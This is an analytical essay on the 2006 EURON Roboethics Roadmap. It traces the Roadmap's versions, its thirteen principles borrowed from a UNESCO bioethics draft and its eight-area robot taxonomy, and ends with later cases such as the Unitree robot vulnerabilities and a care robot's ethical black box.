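# What the 2006 EURON Roboethics Roadmap Says

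## How the Roadmap was made and what it set out to cover

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap is a 42-page document from July 2006 on the ethical problems that robots raise for the people who design, make and use them. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coordinated it after a week-long workshop of roboticists and humanities scholars in Genoa. The Roadmap sorts robots into eight areas, from humanoids to educational toys, and lists benefits, problems and recommendations for each. Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, and he notes in the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) that the name is attractive partly because it recalls "bioethics".

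### From Sanremo to Genoa

Veruggio worked at Italy's National Research Council in Genoa and was president of the Scuola di Robotica, a non-profit association also in Genoa. In early 2004 he chaired the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010) reports that the word "roboethics" did not then appear in any encyclopedia or on Google. EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, began in 2000 and was part of the EU's Sixth Framework Programme for research. It was already producing a roadmap of robotics research for the next 20 years, and in 2005 it funded a "Roboethics Atelier" to write a companion roadmap on ethics. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. They asked each participant for a major contribution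 on their own specialty and a few more on any other topics they wanted to discuss. The group met from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and by Veruggio's count more than 50 people contributed to the resulting document.

In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) announced an Atelier in Rome for October 2005, proposed by the Scuola di Robotica, the French laboratory LAAS and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. It was to produce a survey of the main ethical paradigms in different cultures and religions, and a "Rosetta Stone" of guidelines adjusted to each of them. The 2006 Roadmap contains neither. Its chapter on intercultural dialogue consists of short descriptions of ten organisations and conference series, including the World Transhumanist Association.

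The 2005 outline also grouped the issues by type of problem: jobs, health care, lack of access, terrorism, and legal responsibility. The 2006 Roadmap groups them by type of robot, so it raises a problem such as liability under several headings without discussing it fully under any of them.

It is unclear whether 50 people attended the Atelier in Genoa. The Roadmap has no list of participants, and in a conference paper later that year Veruggio used the same figure, "more than 50", for a wider circle of people who had not been at the Atelier but were to comment on the text. The work went quickly. According to The Economist's *Trust me, I'm a robot* (2006), the group announced its first findings in Palermo in March, the month the workshop ended. The article also says the group was inspired by the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1957.

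### Several documents with nearly the same name

The Roadmap exists in more than one version. Release 1.1, dated July 2006, is the 42-page version that covers all eight areas. Every page is marked "restricted circulation", though the last page also includes an open invitation to comment. The numbering is inconsistent, since the text of Release 1.1 refers to itself as release 1.0 in two places.

Veruggio's *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) is a six-page paper that appeared in December 2006 in the proceedings of Humanoids'06, a conference on humanoid robots (pp. 612–617). Its title makes it easy to mistake for the full Roadmap. The paper repeats the Roadmap's introduction and statement of scope almost word for word, but it reproduces only one of the eight areas, the one on humanoids. It also omits the thirteen principles, taken from human rights and bioethics, that come before the areas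 in Release 1.1. Someone who read only the paper could reasonably conclude that the Roadmap was about humanoids.

*Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), an article published the same month in the International Review of Information Ethics, reproduces even less of the original. It explains how the contributors built the classification but lists none of the eight areas or thirteen principles. Fiorella Operto was Veruggio's colleague at the Scuola di Robotica.

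Release 1.2 followed in 2007, for a roboethics workshop at the IEEE robotics conference (ICRA) in Rome that April. That is probably why later authors often date the Roadmap to 2007, as Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) do in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*. PT-AI's *Policy Documents & Institutions* lists it under 2006 but links to a file labelled 2.1.1. Veruggio and Operto also used the classification in a chapter of the 2008 Springer Handbook of Robotics, and wrote a new version with the roboticist George Bekey for the 2016 edition.

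The plan of Release 1.1 is as follows.

| Chapter | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 5–8 | EURON, the Atelier, scope and method, earlier events in roboethics |
| 2. Ethic and Ethics | 9–13 | Schools of moral theory, the thirteen principles, issues from computer ethics, the precautionary principle (guard against a threatened harm before the science is settled) |
| 3. Ethics in Science and Technology | 13–16 | Types of instrument, from the oath to the law, and conditions for putting them into practice |
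| 4. Universally Adopted Ethical Principles | 16–20 | Declarations, conventions and directives of the UN, UNESCO, the EU and others |
| 5. Intercultural Understanding and Dialogue | 20–22 | Organisations and conferences in related fields |
| 6. Robotics and Ethics | 22–26 | Asimov's Laws, views of what a robot is, attitudes among roboticists, disciplines involved |
| 7. Roboethics Taxonomy | 26–38 | The eight areas and some final recommendations |
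| 8. References | 39–42 | Reading list |

The eight areas, which are the reason to read the document, take up about 13 pages. The Roadmap covers general ethics, codes and institutions for roughly as many pages before it discusses robots in any detail.

### Scope, horizon and exclusions

Veruggio starts by saying what the Roadmap is not. It is not a survey of robotics or a guide to the ethics of science, because robotics was changing almost daily and bodies such as the International Federation of Robotics were already mapping it. It is not a list of questions and answers, because he thought there were no easy answers. He also says it is not a declaration of principles, because a workshop in Genoa was not an institutional committee with the standing to issue one.

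When press reports said South Korea was drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio replied in *Model Behaviour* that a charter ought to contain answers, while roboethics was still "identifying the real questions". That position is a little hard to reconcile with chapter 2 of the Roadmap, which has a list headed "Principles to be followed in Roboethics". The contributors presumably thought they were borrowing those principles from existing declarations, which takes less authority than declaring new ones.

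The Roadmap looks ten years ahead, half the time horizon of EURON's research roadmap, because the state of robotics in 2006 allowed sensible guesses about the next decade but not much beyond it. The contributors therefore set aside as premature, or "only hinted at", the possible emergence in robots of consciousness, free will, self-consciousness, a sense of dignity and emotions. They also set aside the questions of whether it is wrong to regard robots as slaves and whether people owe them the respect, rights and dignity they owe to human workers. The Roadmap does cover what people feel about robots, with an entry in Chapter 2 on emotional bonds with machines, which don't require the machine to have an inner life.

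Veruggio does not always stay within the Roadmap's time horizon. On the first page of the introduction, he forecasts that in the 21st century humanity will coexist with robots, which he calls "the first alien intelligence" it has ever met.

The other large restriction is that the Roadmap deals only with the conduct of designers, manufacturers and users, and leaves out any morality that engineers might program into a robot. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, writes that "ethics in robotics" might mean the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. He argues for addressing all three together, whereas Veruggio and his contributors took up only the second.

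The Roadmap puts roboethics before machine ethics partly because it considers some problems urgent. It mentions terrorism, implants and other augmentations of the human body, and military robots used against populations that have no such technology, and treats these as serious enough to deserve their own investigation. It also holds that machine ethics has to come later, because its premises will be missing until roboethics has taken root in society.

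Veruggio says he excluded machine ethics "for the same reasons" as robot consciousness, but the argument looks weaker for machine ethics. Robot consciousness could safely be postponed in 2006, but a robot can need rules for harmful situations without being conscious. Autonomous weapons are the obvious example, and they fall within the Roadmap's own military area. The ten-year horizon does not answer this objection. The claim about social roots might, if it is right, but Veruggio calls it "absolutely clear" and gives no argument for it.

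Veruggio calls the Roadmap an "Open Work", a directory of topics for others to extend and correct as events required. He wanted parliaments, universities, research laboratories, ethics committees, professional bodies, industry, schools and the mass media to help build it, and called this an experiment in "grassroots science". The list omits patients, consumers and trade unions, which is odd for a document so concerned with care robots and lost jobs. He planned next to have experts who had not attended the Atelier discuss the text online.

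### Four views of what a robot is

Chapter 6 lists four views of what a robot is. Veruggio does not choose among them and writes only that the Roadmap should take them into account.

The simplest view is that robots are nothing but machines. On this view, however sophisticated robots become, they will have no consciousness, no free will and no more autonomy than the designer gave them. Roboethics is then comparable to the applied ethics of any other branch of engineering.

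José María Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, finds an ethical dimension within robots themselves. His premise is that technology is no mere addition to human beings but one of the ways in which they differ from animals, as language is. A humanoid is on this view a symbolic device, which people build to extend their own powers and to act with charity. (In the conference paper the purpose reads differently: there humanity builds humanoids to improve "its capacity of reproducing itself".)

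According to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, artificial agents can be moral patients, which others can treat well or badly, and also moral agents, whose actions can be good or evil. He holds that neither role requires a mind, and calls this view "mind-less morality". It is appealing because people can discuss what an artificial agent does without first settling whether it has feelings or mental states.

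J. Storrs Hall, of the Foresight Institute in the United States, goes furthest and expects robots to become a new species, morally better than their makers. Veruggio had quoted him at greater length in 2005. In that version, Hall argues that people have duties to the future, such as preserving knowledge and the biosphere, and that moral superiors would look after these things better than people do. If people can build such superiors, he concludes, they have a duty to do so. The Roadmap's shorter version omits this condition and contains only a prediction that humanity "will create" machines that exceed it morally.

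The scope that Veruggio chose fits the mere-machine view best. If all the responsibility lies with designers, makers and users, roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics, whatever else one believes about robots. Galván's view is also compatible with this scope, since the intentions he cares about are human ones. Floridi's moral agents fall under the machine ethics that the contributors postponed, and Storrs Hall's new species lies far beyond the ten years the Roadmap covers. The fit with the mere-machine view is imperfect, because on that view a robot never has more autonomy than its designer gave it, but according to the chapter on humanoids, robots that learn may behave in ways their designers cannot predict.

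The Roadmap classifies roboticists as well as views of robots. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui drew up the classification of roboticists from two days of debate at Sanremo, so it records one observer's impression, without numbers. Some roboticists regard their work as strictly technical and see no social or moral responsibility in it. Others have short-term concerns and ask whether a robot is good or bad by the values of their society, for instance whether it respects social conventions or helps elderly people. A third group has long-term concerns, by which Cerqui means the gap between rich and poor countries rather than conscious machines. They ask whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

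By her scheme, the Roadmap is mostly a short-term document. It weighs benefits against problems for each type of robot in turn, and it covers the digital divide and fair access to technology in one line each, in a general list in chapter 2. Veruggio's 2005 account of the scheme also warned that the values behind "good" and "bad" are those of today's industrialised countries. He left this warning out in 2006, which is a pity because the Roadmap was meant to help across cultural and religious differences.

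### Did the Roadmap rest on Asimov's Laws?

*From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research* (De Pagter, 2023) may give readers a quite different impression of the Roadmap. It describes EURON's work on ethics as "based on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics" and as not yet defined in much detail. Asimov, a novelist, published the Laws in 1942. Under them, a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two rules.

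The text of Release 1.1 does not support the claim that the Roadmap is based on Asimov's Laws. Veruggio quotes the Laws on page 23, together with the later one about harm to humanity as a whole, and asks whether they could "become really the Ethics of Robots", but he does not answer. None of the eight areas uses them. Because the Laws are commands for robots, they would have been a strange foundation for a document about the conduct of people.

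The mistake is easy to understand because de Pagter cites the six-page conference paper, which puts the Laws on its first page under their own heading and omits the thirteen principles. The paper also omits the question from Release 1.1 that is most likely to correct a reader's misunderstanding, which is whether roboethics is "the ethics of robots or the ethics of robotic scientists".

His remark about detail is more accurate. The issues he mentions (reliability, predictability, traceability, safety and security) all come from the area on humanoids, the only area the paper includes, but the other seven are no more detailed. Most of their entries are phrases of a few words with no argument.

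## The principles the Roadmap invoked

The Roadmap sets out its ethical groundwork in chapter 2. Section 2.2 lists thirteen principles, beginning with human dignity and ending with the biosphere. The Roadmap does not define any of them, give examples or name a source for the list.

### Where the thirteen principles came from

The Roadmap may have drawn its list of principles from the *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Declaration on 19 October 2005, four months before the workshop in Genoa, and the Roadmap twice cites it by its adoption date. Many of the Declaration's article titles match the Roadmap's list, but some differ and the order is quite different.

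An earlier version, the *Preliminary Draft Declaration on Universal Norms on Bioethics*, matches the Roadmap's list much better. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee (2005), a group of independent experts, issued it in February 2005. Its twelve principles have the same titles as the Roadmap's and appear in the same order, except that the Roadmap splits "Privacy and Confidentiality" in two, making thirteen.

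| Principle in the Roadmap | Article in the draft (February 2005) | Article in the declaration (October 2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and human rights | 4 | 3, same title |
| Equality, justice and equity | 5 | 10, same title |
| Benefit and harm | 6 | 4, same title |
| Respect for cultural diversity and pluralism | 7 | 12, same title |
| Non-discrimination and non-stigmatization | 8 | 11, same title |
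| Autonomy and individual responsibility | 9 | 5, same title |
| Informed consent | 10 | 6, "Consent" |
| Privacy | 11, with confidentiality | 9, with confidentiality |
| Confidentiality | 11, with privacy | 9, with privacy |
| Solidarity and cooperation | 12 | 13, same title |
| Social responsibility | 13 | 14, "Social responsibility and health" |
| Sharing of benefits | 14 | 15, same title |
| Responsibility towards the biosphere | 15 | 17, "Protection of the environment, the biosphere and biodiversity" |

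Section 3.11 of the Roadmap also matches the draft. It has the heading "Conditions for Implementation" and eight entries, from decision-making and honesty to risk assessment and transnational practices. The draft has the same heading and the same eight topics in the same order, while the adopted declaration lacks the heading and does not include all eight topics. So the contributors almost certainly worked from the draft but cited the final text. The mistake was easy to make because UNESCO adopted the title that the committee had recommended for its draft.

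Three articles of the adopted declaration have no counterpart in the Roadmap's list. They cover people who lack the capacity to consent, respect for human vulnerability and personal integrity, and the protection of future generations. The committee's February text included a paragraph on people who cannot consent, in its article on informed consent, and mentioned future generations in its statement of aims. The Roadmap copied only the article titles, so it omits both subjects.

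The gap on consent is probably the most serious of the three. Under Article 7 of the declaration, researchers may normally involve people who cannot consent only for those people's own direct health benefit, and must respect a refusal. The Roadmap's eight areas include robot toys and assistive technology, many of whose users are small children or people with dementia. A designer cannot work out how to treat these users from the words "informed consent" alone.

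### What the terms mean

The Roadmap doesn't explain these terms, so the draft is the best guide to their meaning. "Benefit and harm" means that a decision should aim to benefit the person concerned and minimize possible harm. "Autonomy" means that people should be free to make their own decisions, and should take responsibility for them and respect the autonomy of others. This entry is easy to misread in the Roadmap because roboticists also use "autonomy" for a machine's ability to act without an operator.

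Privacy concerns the person, while the related principle of confidentiality concerns information about the person, which others should use only for the purpose for which they collected it. In the draft, "social responsibility" means steering scientific progress towards the common good, for instance towards health care, clean water and less poverty, and has little to do with the conduct of companies. "Sharing of benefits" gives society as a whole, and developing countries in particular, a claim on the results of research. These benefits can be new treatments, access to knowledge or help for the people who took part.

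The committee wrote these principles for medicine and the life and social sciences. They apply well to a surgical robot but less well to a robot in the street. For example, the draft's consent rules cover patients and research subjects, but not a pedestrian who walks past a robot's camera.

### What governments had taken out of the draft

It matters which text the contributors used, because governments did more than rearrange the articles. Delegates from 90 states negotiated over the draft in 2005, and a cable from the US mission to UNESCO, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005), describes the final round in June. The US delegation reported that it had removed the "special responsibility" of human beings for the environment and replaced the draft's "muddled and potentially troublesome" version of the precautionary principle with a milder provision on risk.

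The two texts support this account, though diplomats writing home have reasons to exaggerate their successes. In the adopted declaration, human beings have only a "role" in protecting the environment, and the article on risk calls for "appropriate assessment and adequate management". The Roadmap's thirteenth principle, "Responsibility towards the biosphere", therefore uses a title that governments had rejected eight months before the Genoa workshop.

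According to another US cable on Scoop, the American representative at an informal meeting before the June session asked what "responsibility" to the biosphere meant and warned against creating "undefined duties". Australia worried that the next generation could use the term to claim legal rights. Whatever the motives, the question about meaning was fair, and it is harder to answer for the Roadmap, which lacks the sentence of explanation that the draft had under the title.

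The contributors probably had a copy of the draft and did not check it against the final version. Nothing suggests that they preferred the draft on principle.

### Rights, information and engineering

Chapter 4 of the Roadmap adds the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which the EU's institutions proclaimed in Nice in December 2000. The Roadmap marks twelve of the Charter's rights as "articles of interest". Some, such as human dignity and the protection of personal data, overlap with the thirteen principles. The right to the integrity of the person, meaning body and mind, is more specific than anything in section 2.2 and applies directly to implants. The twelve also include the right to work, consumer protection, and the rights of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The thirteen principles name none of these. A list based on the Charter would have suited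 robotics better than one based on bioethics, because these rights concern the people most likely to encounter a robot in a factory or at home.

The rest of the European material is less well chosen. The Roadmap lists a regulation on tracing genetically modified food, a protocol against human cloning and, twice, the data protection directive. It omits the EU directives on machinery safety and liability for defective products, which were both in force in 2006 and covered nearly every robot on sale. The most practical item is a rule that required applicants for Sixth Framework Programme funding to include a section on their project's ethical issues and how they would deal with them.

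From computer ethics the contributors borrow four topics known as PAPA: privacy, accuracy, property and access. They call these "Codes of Ethics", but PAPA is a set of questions. The wording is that of Richard Mason, a scholar of information systems, in *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age* (1986), whom they do not name in that passage:

- Privacy: what must people reveal about themselves to others, and what may they keep to themselves?
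- Accuracy: who is responsible for errors in information, and how can the injured party be made whole?
- Property: who owns information and the channels that carry it, and what is a fair price?
- Accessibility: what information does a person or organisation have a right to obtain?

Mason's examples, which the Roadmap unfortunately leaves out, show why the questions suit robots. On accuracy, he describes a lobster boat that sailed into a storm in 1980 because one weather buoy was out of service and the forecasting computer had placed the storm too far east. A crewman drowned. A robot that acts on a faulty sensor raises the same question of who answers for the error. On property, Mason compares the artificial intelligence of his day with the Jacquard loom, which captured the skill of Lyon's weavers in punched cards and transferred it to whoever owned the machine. He asks how experts should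 be paid when engineers put their knowledge into software. One could ask the same about a factory worker whose movements a robot copies.

For engineering ethics, the Roadmap reproduces five duties from the American Council of Engineering Companies. Engineers should put public safety, health and welfare first, work only within their competence, make truthful public statements, act as faithful agents of their clients and avoid improper solicitation of work. The Roadmap singles out security and reliability as the most important concerns. The duties to the public and to the client can conflict when a client wants a product on the market early. The duty to the public then takes priority because it is described as "paramount", but the thirteen principles have no such ranking.

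### Repair and enhancement

The contributors cite Wagner, Cannon and Van der Loos on neuro-robotics, the linking of robotic devices to the nervous system. The same technology may compensate for a function that a person lacks "compared to the majority of humans", or it may raise someone's abilities above those of the majority. The three ask whether some enhancements are unethical, and whether a technology could be unacceptable as a whole even though it can repair as well as enhance.

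Comparison with the majority makes it difficult to distinguish repair from enhancement. A powered leg brace is repair when it lets a paralysed person walk and enhancement when a healthy warehouse worker wears it, so classifying the device requires knowing who wears it. The baseline can also change. If most workers wore such braces, a worker without one would lack something the majority had, and providing one would count as repair.

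The thirteen principles do not settle whether adults should be free to enhance themselves. Autonomy supports it, but equality and the sharing of benefits count against it if only the rich can afford enhancement or if employers begin to expect it. Veruggio and his contributors leave the question open, in keeping with their refusal to issue a declaration of principles.

### The precautionary principle

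Section 2.4 advises professionals who work with sensitive technologies to apply the precautionary principle. Under this principle, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The Roadmap quotes this wording from the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which scientists and others agreed on in 1998.

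The Roadmap quotes one sentence from a statement of the precautionary principle and omits the sentences that make it demanding. In the full statement, the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic and must include the people who may be affected. Those deciding must also examine all the alternatives, "including no action". For a new care robot, the manufacturer would have to show that it is safe, patients would have a say, and not introducing it would remain a real option. The sentence the Roadmap quotes requires only "precautionary measures", which might include something as minor as a warning label.

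The Roadmap then claims that several other rules "derive" from the precautionary principle: non-instrumentalisation (not using people merely as means), non-discrimination, informed consent and equity, a sense of reciprocity, and data protection. This is hard to accept, because the precautionary principle is about what to do when harm is uncertain. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation whose risks are known exactly, and refusing someone a service because of their race is wrong even if the effects are predictable.

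The history does not support the claim either. Chapter 4 of the Roadmap includes the Nuremberg Code of the late 1940s (which requires consent), the 1965 UN convention against racial discrimination and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. The oldest source the Roadmap gives for the precautionary principle is the Rio Declaration of 1992.

A looser reading is more plausible. Informed consent can work as a precaution because it lets people decide whether to take an uncertain risk, and data protection limits harms that nobody can foresee when the data are collected. But this reading treats consent as one way to be cautious and doesn't explain why people are owed it. The UNESCO draft reverses the Roadmap's order, since Article 22 requires precautionary measures to comply with the principles and with human rights.

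Veruggio and Operto's December 2006 article repeats the claim but omits the thirteen principles, so it presents informed consent and non-discrimination only as by-products of precaution.

The section ends with a caveat from the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini that "precaution should not produce paralysis of science and technology". The Roadmap does not say how much precaution is enough. A robotics laboratory could adopt this version of the precautionary principle without changing much, given the caveat and the missing lines on the burden of proof and on taking no action.

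### Universal principles and cultural difference

Chapter 2 begins by saying that definitions of good and bad vary with age, culture and society, and that different cultures and religions have different ideas of life, human dignity, freedom and privacy. Chapter 4, however, is titled "Universally Adopted Ethical Principles" and refers to principles adopted by "most nations, Cultures and People of the World". It includes dignity and privacy among these shared principles, although Chapter 2 lists both as ideas that vary.

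The two chapters are compatible if nations have agreed on the words without agreeing on what they mean. That is quite common in diplomacy, but if a camera in a care home violates dignity in one country and not in another, an engineer cannot use a principle that contains only the word "dignity" to decide whether to install it.

"Universally adopted" is also too strong for the material. The longest list in chapter 4 consists of texts from the EU and the Council of Europe. The material includes both conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which the Roadmap describes in chapter 3 as "neither legally nor morally binding". The thirteen principles come from a draft that met "widespread dissatisfaction" among member states, according to the US cable on Scoop.

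Under Article 12 of the UNESCO declaration, people should give due regard to cultural diversity, but nobody may invoke it to infringe human dignity, human rights or the other principles. The draft had nearly the same rule. The Roadmap's contributors copied only the titles of the principles, and losing this limit weakens their list more than anything else they left out. A reader who sees only the title, "Respect for Cultural Diversity and Pluralism", could take cultural diversity to have the same standing as human rights.

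*Universal draft declaration on bioethics and human rights* (2005), an essay in the journal Developing World Bioethics, criticises UNESCO's approach, arguing that universal principles should rest on the differences between cultures' values as well as on what they share. It also criticises UNESCO's draft declaration for disregarding the structural inequalities that affect health. The first point has some merit, because a rule that culture may not override dignity works only if people agree on what dignity is, and chapter 2 of the Roadmap denies that they do. The cross-cultural survey that Veruggio announced in 2005 might have helped here.

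Section 3.12 partly addresses conflicts between principles. It advises anyone who puts a code into practice to provide guidelines for reconciling principles that appear contradictory. It gives two examples: collective guidelines may threaten an individual's moral autonomy, and the public's demand for accountability may threaten a profession's autonomy. Neither example involves a robot, but chapter 2 names a conflict that does, between privacy and the traceability of actions.

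The Roadmap refers readers to the UNESCO declaration of October 2005 for the method of reconciling principles. Article 26 of the declaration calls the principles "complementary and interrelated" and asks readers to consider each in the context of the others, but it does not cover what to do when two of them conflict. Under Article 29 of the draft declaration, people were to resolve a conflict by balancing all the principles relevant in the circumstances. This gave limited guidance, since it left open how much each principle weighs.

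## Humanoids, home robots and networked robots

Chapter 7 of the Roadmap divides robots into eight areas: humanoids, advanced production systems (industrial robots), adaptive robot servants and intelligent homes, network robotics, outdoor robotics, health care and life quality, military robotics, and "edutainment", which covers educational kits, toys and entertainment. The section on each area begins with a short description of the technology.

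Other robotics organisations classified robots by technology or by application. Veruggio wanted to group them by the problems they pose to society, and to address the current situation before imagined ones. In practice he adopted the classification from EURON's research roadmap "with few modifications". EURON had drawn up that classification to plan research, which helps explain why problems such as liability recur. The same line about liability appears under homes, networks and military robots. According to the chapter, humanoids raise nearly all the problems of the other areas.

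Veruggio also writes that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with "dramatic situations". This seems inconsistent with the accident record. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recounts how an industrial robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, probably the first such death, and cites a US count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Veruggio may have meant that robotics had not had a public scandal on the scale of those in nuclear physics.

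### Why a learning robot is hard to predict

Humanoids get the fullest treatment, about three of the chapter's 13 pages, and the only sustained argument in the taxonomy.

According to the Roadmap, humanoids would work in homes and hospitals, which change all the time, so they must learn their surroundings, including the living beings in them, and be able to tell people from objects. They must also learn by trial and error, which requires some internal way of judging whether an action went well. The designers supply an initial model of the world and, almost inevitably, their own idea of what intelligence is. Experience then changes how the robot behaves. A robot that acts on what it has learned has a degree of autonomy, and in some situations it will do things that its designers could not predict.

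None of this requires consciousness. The Roadmap defines intelligence operationally and uses "autonomy" and "self knowledge" only in an engineering sense. Suppose a robot has learned to bring a walking stick whenever its owner stands up. It may also bring one when a visitor stands up, and the visitor may trip over it whether or not the robot feels anything.

The argument is sound, and later work makes it more precise. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, explain that the usual methods of verifying a safety-critical system assume that its behaviour will never change. Learning changes a system's behaviour, so the verification probably no longer holds afterwards. They add that engineers can hardly ever work out why a neural network made a particular decision. This applies even to a network that stopped learning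 before it left the factory, so a manufacturer could switch off learning in every robot it sells and still be unable to explain what one of them did.

### Problems and recommendations for humanoids

The first problem on the list is the reliability of the robot's internal evaluation, since a robot that misjudges its own actions will learn the wrong lessons. The list continues with unpredictability, traceability, identification, safety, and security against people who might take control of a robot. A second group of problems is social. Humanoids may replace human workers. People may become attached to them, fear them or feel subordinate to them, and children may confuse the real with the artificial. Humanoids could also be "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings" long before any robot is conscious.

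The contributors recommend that standards committees set up working groups to study possible international rules on five points.

| Point | Proposed measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Operators can limit a robot's autonomy when its correct behaviour is not guaranteed | Unpredictable or dangerous actions |
| Security | Hardware and software keys against improper or illegal use | Hostile control of the robot |
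| Traceability | A recorder like an aircraft's black box | Finding out what the robot did and why |
| Identifiability | Serial and identification numbers, as on cars | Finding out which robot did it |
| Privacy | Encryption and passwords for sensitive data | Missing from the humanoid list, but present under homes and networks |

These are sensible engineering measures, but the one on safety has a logical problem. By the chapter's own argument, nobody can ever guarantee the behaviour of a robot that learns, so the condition for limiting its autonomy always holds. A usable rule would have to name a level of risk, or particular actions, such as lifting a person, that always need human approval. Identification numbers are also less useful than the comparison with cars suggests. A number plate identifies a car's owner through a public register, and the Roadmap does not propose one for robots.

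The social problems get much less attention, and none of the recommendations deals with lost jobs, attachment or the use of humanoids to control people. A recorder in every humanoid could make the last problem worse. Besides the five points, the Roadmap asks engineers to keep up with the long-term effects of their work and to adopt the spirit of the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration of 2004. According to the declaration, next-generation robots "will be partners that coexist with human beings", will help people physically and psychologically, and will contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These are optimistic forecasts, and they come just after a list of fears, panic and disturbed children.

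### Robot servants and intelligent homes

On home robots, the Roadmap first describes indoor service robots in language close to a sales brochure. Cleaners are "never tired", babysitters are patient and talkative, and assistants to the elderly are always available. The more interesting idea is "ubiquitous robotics", which extends home automation by connecting sensors, computers and appliances throughout the house. The home robot is then a single distributed machine, "able to perceive every aspect of the environment and of the beings living inside". It manages heating, cleaning, food, laundry, security, entertainment and health care.

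The Roadmap lists two benefits, a better quality of life and increased safety and security. The problems are addiction to technology (listed twice), safety, security, privacy, unpredictable behaviour resulting from machine learning, liability, and psychological problems for people in "robotized environments". Most of these worries have lasted. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots from 2006 to 2023 and found concerns about emotional attachment, physical dependency, loss of human contact, constant data collection and unclear responsibility. It classed 24 of the papers under health care and only one under the home, so there has been less research on the home, where the Roadmap expected robots to see everything.

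The Roboethics Roadmap makes three recommendations, none of them on liability: update safety and security standards, take account of intelligent environments in privacy legislation, and monitor the mental health of lonely people whom such environments assist. The first has been partly carried out through ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard that covers the safety of mobile servant robots and other personal care robots, but not ethical hazards. The third is humane, but the easy way to monitor people in a house full of sensors is to use the sensors, which adds to the privacy problem that the second recommendation is meant to reduce.

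### Networked robots and robot teams

The contributors expected all robots to be connected to the web. People would operate them remotely, and the robots would share data and learn together. Once the web was as fast as a robot's internal network, the robot would "explode into a set of specialised systems distributed over the net". They also described "robot ecology", meaning large teams of different robots that divide up the work themselves when distance, signal delay or a lack of local information rules out central control. Suggested uses include surveillance, gardening and making medicines.

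The Roboethics Roadmap lists five problems: the dependence of basic services on complex systems, unpredictable team behaviour, liability, hacking and privacy. Its one recommendation for them is to update international fault-tolerance standards to allow for "cross-effect complexity", presumably faults in one part that cause trouble in another. Fault tolerance means that a system keeps working when some of its parts fail. This is relevant to the dependence of basic services and perhaps to unpredictable team behaviour, but it does little against an intelligent attacker and nothing for privacy or liability.

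The EURON Roboethics Roadmap also lists reliability as a benefit, because a team of robots can keep working "even after losing most of its parts". That is true if the robots fail independently, but robots of the same model may share a flaw and fail together.

Robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree are a good example. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a weakness in the wireless set-up of two humanoid and two four-legged models that gave an attacker complete control. An infected robot could also infect others nearby without human help. The robots did have security keys, as the Roadmap recommended, but the keys were built into the software, and one of the researchers who found the weakness had already published them. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public in September because, they say, the company had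 stopped replying. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes.

A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid that could also let an attack spread between robots (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far an attack would spread in a warehouse. Unitree handled the report much better this time and fixed the fault on its own servers within about two months, but the flaws in the robot itself are harder to repair. The G1 costs about $20,000, whereas the Roadmap expected humanoids to be so expensive and delicate that people would use them only where a human shape was needed. It did not foresee fleets of them.

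### A care robot with a black box

Chapter 2 of the Roadmap mentions the conflict between privacy and traceability, but the section on humanoids recommends both without mentioning the conflict again. The conflict is easiest to see with a care robot in someone's home.

The most developed version of the Roadmap's black box is the "ethical black box", which the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It continuously records a robot's sensor data and internal state so investigators can find out how and why an accident happened. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield proposes that the law require one in every robot.

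Winfield and colleagues illustrate the black box's use with a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman in a flat full of sensors, climbs on a chair, slips and falls. Her robot should call for help but does not, and a neighbour finds her. The black box holds the previous 24 hours of data: where the robot, Rose and any visitors were, what the robot did, and samples of everything it sensed or put out. Investigators learn from these records that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the flat's sensors, and that its camera data were faulty. The robot had announced the connection problem aloud, but Rose probably did not understand it. The investigators also learn from interviews that a cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

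The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend a backup connection and alerts that go to an engineer instead of Rose. Without the recorder they would have had little evidence, since Rose remembers nothing after the fall and the paramedic noticed only that the robot was moving aimlessly.

The same 24 hours of data also record the private lives of Rose and other people. The cleaner spent an hour in the flat and found Rose chatty, so a recorder that samples the microphones has probably kept some of their conversation. Rose may have agreed to being recorded, but nothing in the story suggests that anyone asked the cleaner.

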